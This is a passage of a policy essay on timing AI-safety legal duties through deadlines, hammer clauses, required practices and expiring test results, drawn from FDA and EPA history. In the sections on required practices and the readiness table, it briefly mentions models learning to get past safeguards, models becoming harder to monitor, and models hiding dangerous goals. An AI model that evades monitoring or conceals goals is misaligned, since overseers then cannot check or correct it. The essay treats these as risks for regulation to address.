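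Legislators can combine several tools for timing a duty and keeping it current:

| Tool | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Duties that need no new test | The date may arrive before the test |
| Event trigger | A test is likely, but nobody knows when | The event may never happen |
| Trigger with backstop | A test is likely, but waiting for it does harm | A late trigger can cut preparation time |
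| Hammer clause | An agency could write the rule but may not finish it | It may rush |
| Required practices | Nobody can measure the hazard, but a practice reduces it | The practice may stop working unnoticed |
| Scheduled review | Tests that age slowly | The agency may be late |
| Expiry of results | Products or tests that change quickly | Evaluators must keep testing |

A fixed date lets companies plan and gives people a clearer case in court if the agency is late. Wu reports that Gersen and O'Connell found that deadlines speed up rules by about 100 days on average. That is a small gain if the test needs years of research.

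The statute's wording also matters. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* describes a suit to make the government protect two kinds of fish. The court refused because the statute provided that officials "may" prepare a plan, so they had no duty to prepare one. Even when an agency has a duty to act, a court can order it to issue a rule but can't dictate the rule's content. A judge could therefore make an agency write a rule on AI testing, but couldn't supply the test.

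Setting a fixed number of days for reviewing each product carries another risk, as American drug regulation illustrates. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had faced no time limits on its reviews for two decades when Congress introduced deadlines in 1992, along with industry fees to pay for more staff. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines. Those drugs later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times, including withdrawals from the market and severe warnings.

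Data on the FDA's advisory committees suggest that the deadlines left less time for the last stage of a review, when officials discuss warnings and how to manage a drug's risks. Some of those drugs may have been riskier anyway, and although the researchers used statistical matching to allow for this, matching can't rule it out completely. They also accept that the deadlines might do more good than harm if patients got useful drugs sooner.

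Rushed decisions also occur without legal deadlines. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li studied surges of drug approvals at the end of the month or year. They propose, among other things, a "holding tank", in which officials re-review some drugs approved during a surge before final approval. Reviewers of AI models could do the same when an evaluation ends in a rush, and the developer could offer limited access in the meantime.

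If a deadline depends on an event and has no backstop date, as in the FRONTIER Act, anyone who benefits from delay has a reason to prevent the event. A backstop date, like the one in the European Commission's proposal, solves that problem, but companies can have less time to prepare if the event happens late.

The American drinking water law partly solves the problem of lost preparation time. It set a schedule for a series of rules on disinfectants. If one rule was late, the later ones could be postponed only as far as needed to preserve the planned intervals, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 42* (2021). An AI law could guarantee companies six months between the publication of a test method and the duty to use it. It would also need an outer limit, or repeated delays could postpone the duty indefinitely.

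Triggers can also end a ban instead of starting a duty. In 1984 Congress immediately banned companies from putting bulk liquid hazardous waste in salt domes, underground mines and caves. Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, the ban on each site would last until EPA had found the practice safe, issued standards and granted the site a permit, so companies that wanted to use such sites had a reason to help EPA finish. The same design could suit a few extreme uses of AI that nobody yet depends on, but banning all new frontier models until a test exists would be far more disruptive.

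### Hammer clauses in the 1984 waste law

The salt dome ban was part of the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments, which set at least 44 deadlines for EPA, according to Mastrodimos (2023). Some had "hammers", which EPA defined as requirements that take effect by statute if the agency fails to issue regulations by certain dates.

Congress wanted companies to treat hazardous waste before burying it, and told EPA to set the treatment standards. EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Second Third Scheduled Wastes* (1989) explains the schedule and the fallback for each group:

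| Wastes | Deadline | Fallback if EPA set no standard | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | Nov 1986 | Ban on most land disposal | Rule one day early |
| Certain toxic or corrosive wastes | July 1987 | Ban on most land disposal | Rule on time, with the ban in force for some wastes |
| One third of the other listed wastes | Aug 1988 | Limits on landfills and ponds | Rule on time, with the limits in force for some wastes |
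| Another third | June 1989 | Limits on landfills and ponds | Rule on time, with the limits in force for some wastes |
| All remaining wastes | May 1990 | Ban on all land disposal | Rule on the day |
| Wastes listed after 1984 | 6 months after listing | None | EPA missed the deadline |

Lawyers called the limits on landfills and ponds a "soft hammer". A company could use these sites only if they met the technical requirements for new ones and it certified that it had looked for treatment and found no practical alternative. The total ban set for May 1990 was the "hard hammer". EPA (1990) issued its last scheduled rule, which covered 349 listed wastes and several other groups, on the day the ban would have taken effect.

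The last row of the table is a useful comparison because it involved the same agency and kind of work, but no hammer. An environmental group sued EPA over the missed deadlines, and EPA agreed to a new timetable. EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* records that the resulting rules came out between 1991 and 1998. The rules also had to address a separate lawsuit about existing standards.

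The comparison is imperfect because six months was much less time than EPA had for the other groups, and the hammers may have drawn staff away from work without them. But EPA often missed its deadlines, and it met five in a row when missing them had automatic consequences, which is strong evidence that the hammers worked.

EPA also had a manageable task. This mattered because a hammer that can make an agency finish a rule still can't make scientists solve a problem by a certain day. EPA based the standards on the best treatment methods that companies had already demonstrated, such as incineration, so it didn't have to develop a new test of how much buried waste was safe. EPA could also give companies up to two more years where the country lacked treatment capacity.

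Hammer provisions also have side effects. The Congressional Research Service cites a case study in which an agency neglected other duties, left decisions to junior staff and arguably had too little time to resolve scientific questions.

A 1990 law on food labels used a different kind of hammer, under which the FDA's proposed rules would become final if the agency didn't issue final rules within 24 months. Magill (1995), in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, found that this pushed the FDA to settle the main questions. It also strengthened the agency, which wanted new labels, against the companies that would have to use them and against others in the executive branch, because opponents could no longer win by delaying. For an AI test, though, the fallback would be an unfinished protocol, which would be safe to impose only if evaluators had already validated most of it.

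Congress has also withheld part of the budget of some transport offices until they issued a rule. This is a poor choice when an agency is late because it lacks staff. As Carpenter and colleagues point out, cutting a slow agency's budget may make it slower.

Wu proposes rewarding agencies instead, by having courts review a rule less strictly if the agency issues it on time. Wu thinks this would work best when speed matters most and the agency lacks resources, but not when the agency disagrees with what Congress wants. It seems a poor approach for a rule with a pass mark. Full court review stopped NHTSA from enforcing airbag rules with an unreliable crash dummy, and less strict review might have allowed the agency to use it.

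For AI, a soft hammer looks more realistic than a ban. If an agency missed its deadline for approving a test of hacking ability, developers could still release models, but only with the safeguards they would use if the model had that ability, and only after certifying that they had run the best test available. A total ban would put more pressure on the agency, but also on Congress, which would probably postpone the ban.

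### Required practices where nobody can measure the hazard

EPA sets a maximum level for most contaminants in drinking water. But the law lets it require a treatment technique instead if the agency finds that it is not "economically or technologically feasible to ascertain the level of the contaminant". EPA's *Reviewing Treatment Methods for Six-Year Review of Drinking Water Standards* defines a treatment technique as an enforceable procedure or level of technological performance. EPA uses treatment techniques for viruses, the parasites *Giardia* and *Cryptosporidium*, lead and several other contaminants.

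In 1986, for example, Congress gave EPA 18 months to decide when water companies that use rivers and lakes must filter their water. A company that had to filter got another 18 months to comply. States could accept other measures for water from protected, uninhabited land, but only with evidence that these removed or killed more germs than filtering and chlorine would.

The law lets EPA use this approach only after the agency formally finds that measurement isn't feasible. EPA also can't base the requirement on laboratory results alone and must examine how well the technology works under field conditions.

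An AI law could require developers to secure a model's weights, release the model in stages, monitor its use and report serious incidents. Legislators could set a fixed date for these duties because none of them depends on a test score. However, the evidence that these practices work is weaker than the evidence for water filters. It also may not last, because a model, unlike a parasite, might learn to get past the safeguards, and AISI has found that models are already becoming harder to monitor. Regulators should therefore test the practices regularly, for example by having people try to defeat the monitoring.

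### Scheduled reviews and expiring results

The EPA must review each drinking water standard at least every six years, and any revision must protect people's health at least as well as the old standard. The second condition would be valuable in an AI law because it would stop a regulator from replacing an outdated test with an easier one.

EPA's timetable for regulating a contaminant would be too slow for AI. Once EPA decides to regulate, it has 24 months to propose a standard and 18 more to finish it, and the standard normally takes effect three years later. Over those six and a half years, an AI ability that doubles every six months would double 13 times. EPA can act faster on urgent threats by issuing an interim standard before it finishes its analysis. It must then publish the analysis within three years and reissue or revise the standard within five. An AI regulator could use the same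 approach with much shorter deadlines.

A scheduled review has little force if nothing happens when the agency misses it. Expiry dates are stronger, because an old result stops counting unless somebody renews it. The right period depends on how fast models improve and how large a safety margin the developer keeps:

```
expiry = doubling time × log2(safety margin)
```

A developer with a twofold margin acts when a model reaches half the dangerous level. Its test results could stay valid for six months if abilities double every six months, or for four months if they double every four. With a margin of 1.5, the results could stay valid for only 3.5 or 2.3 months, respectively.

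This formula suits a developer that keeps training stronger models. Test results for an unchanged model might stay valid longer, but they would still need an expiry date because outsiders can improve its tools. Expiry has less effect on models whose weights people can download.

### Matching the duty to the test

A regulator can place a test at one of three levels of readiness by asking whether anyone has validated it and, if so, whether it meets the timing condition. All the periods below are suggestions:

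| | No valid test | Valid but short-lived test | Stable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Whether a model hides a dangerous goal | Whether it can break into a simulated network | Whether a system logs the events the law lists |
| Duty | Give assessors access, run the best available checks, report the results and follow required practices | Have an independent evaluator test for the named risk with a current method | Pass a named test |
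| Clock | Fixed date, 6 months after enactment, then before each release | Starts when enough evaluators qualify, with a backstop after 18 months; results expire after 4 months | Fixed date, with a year to prepare and a review every 2 years |
| If the regulator or evaluator is late | Developers use the reporting list in the statute | Limited release, with safeguards for a dangerous model | The regulator's validated draft applies |
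| If the developer is late | No wider release until it files | No wider release until it cooperates | No new sales until it passes |

**Where no valid test exists**, the duty should concern what the developer does and discloses. Interpretability checks belong at this level for now. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications. For instance, a developer might have to explain why it believes its testers could draw out everything the model can do. Reviewers can find gaps in such an argument even if they have no better test.

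Barnett and Thiergart would also stop AI development if the justifications were inadequate. They think nobody can yet justify some of the assumptions for models that act on their own, so this rule could halt much frontier development at once. Legislators who want such a halt should vote for it openly rather than let it depend on how strictly reviewers read a form. The duty in the table only requires the developer to file the report. That duty is easier to enforce but can't stop a dangerous model, so the law would also need an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

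**Where a valid test won't last**, the law should name the risk and leave the choice of test to the evaluator. The default matters most here, because evaluators will sometimes be late. Under a limited release, the developer could offer the model to a small group of vetted customers until the evaluation is finished. The public would avoid most of the risk of an untested model, and the developer would still earn some money. A developer that caused the delay by withholding access shouldn't be allowed a limited release.

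The backstop needs its own default in case too few evaluators qualify in time. Government testers could test the most capable models first, and the other developers could use any evaluator that met minimum conditions in the statute. This would be worse than having enough qualified evaluators, but better than dropping the testing requirement because of the shortage.

When a test is stable, a pass mark is reasonable, and companies benefit from knowing it early. Few tests of frontier models' capabilities seem likely to become stable soon. Checks of records and security procedures are better candidates for a pass mark because what they check changes more slowly than the models do.

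A test can also move down a level. If a named test becomes saturated, the regulator should be able to suspend it and switch to the duty for short-lived tests without waiting for a new rule.

### Vague duties, capture and permanent postponement

A law that only requires "appropriate testing" lets a developer do very little. Legislators can be specific without naming a test by stating which harm the evaluator must look for, what decision depends on the result, and what evidence the developer must hand over and when. They can also require the evaluator to explain in advance which result would count against release. A court or regulator could check whether these requirements were met even if the test changed every few months.

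Developers may try to influence the system in their favour, especially if they choose and pay their evaluators. A regulator could assign the evaluators instead, and have government staff repeat a sample of the tests. Developers would also have a reason to argue that no valid test exists, since that level has no pass mark. People with no stake in the answer should therefore decide whether a valid test exists, publish their reasons, and revisit the question every year.

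Hammers can make this problem worse. When a ban is approaching, companies want the agency to finish a rule, even a weak one. The waste law limited this danger by requiring treatment to substantially reduce the waste's toxicity or its ability to spread. An AI law with a hammer would need a similar minimum standard.

The law can cap each extension to prevent permanent postponement. The waste law limited national extensions to two years, and extensions for a single applicant to one year, renewable once. Congress also had to limit how long existing waste sites could operate under lighter interim rules. Sites could stay under those rules until they got a full permit, so they had little reason to seek one. In 1984 Congress gave land disposal sites a year to submit a full application or lose their interim status.

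No clause can stop legislators from changing the law later, as the EU did with its high-risk rules. They are less likely to change it if companies can realistically meet the deadline, which is another reason to start with duties that don't need a pass mark.
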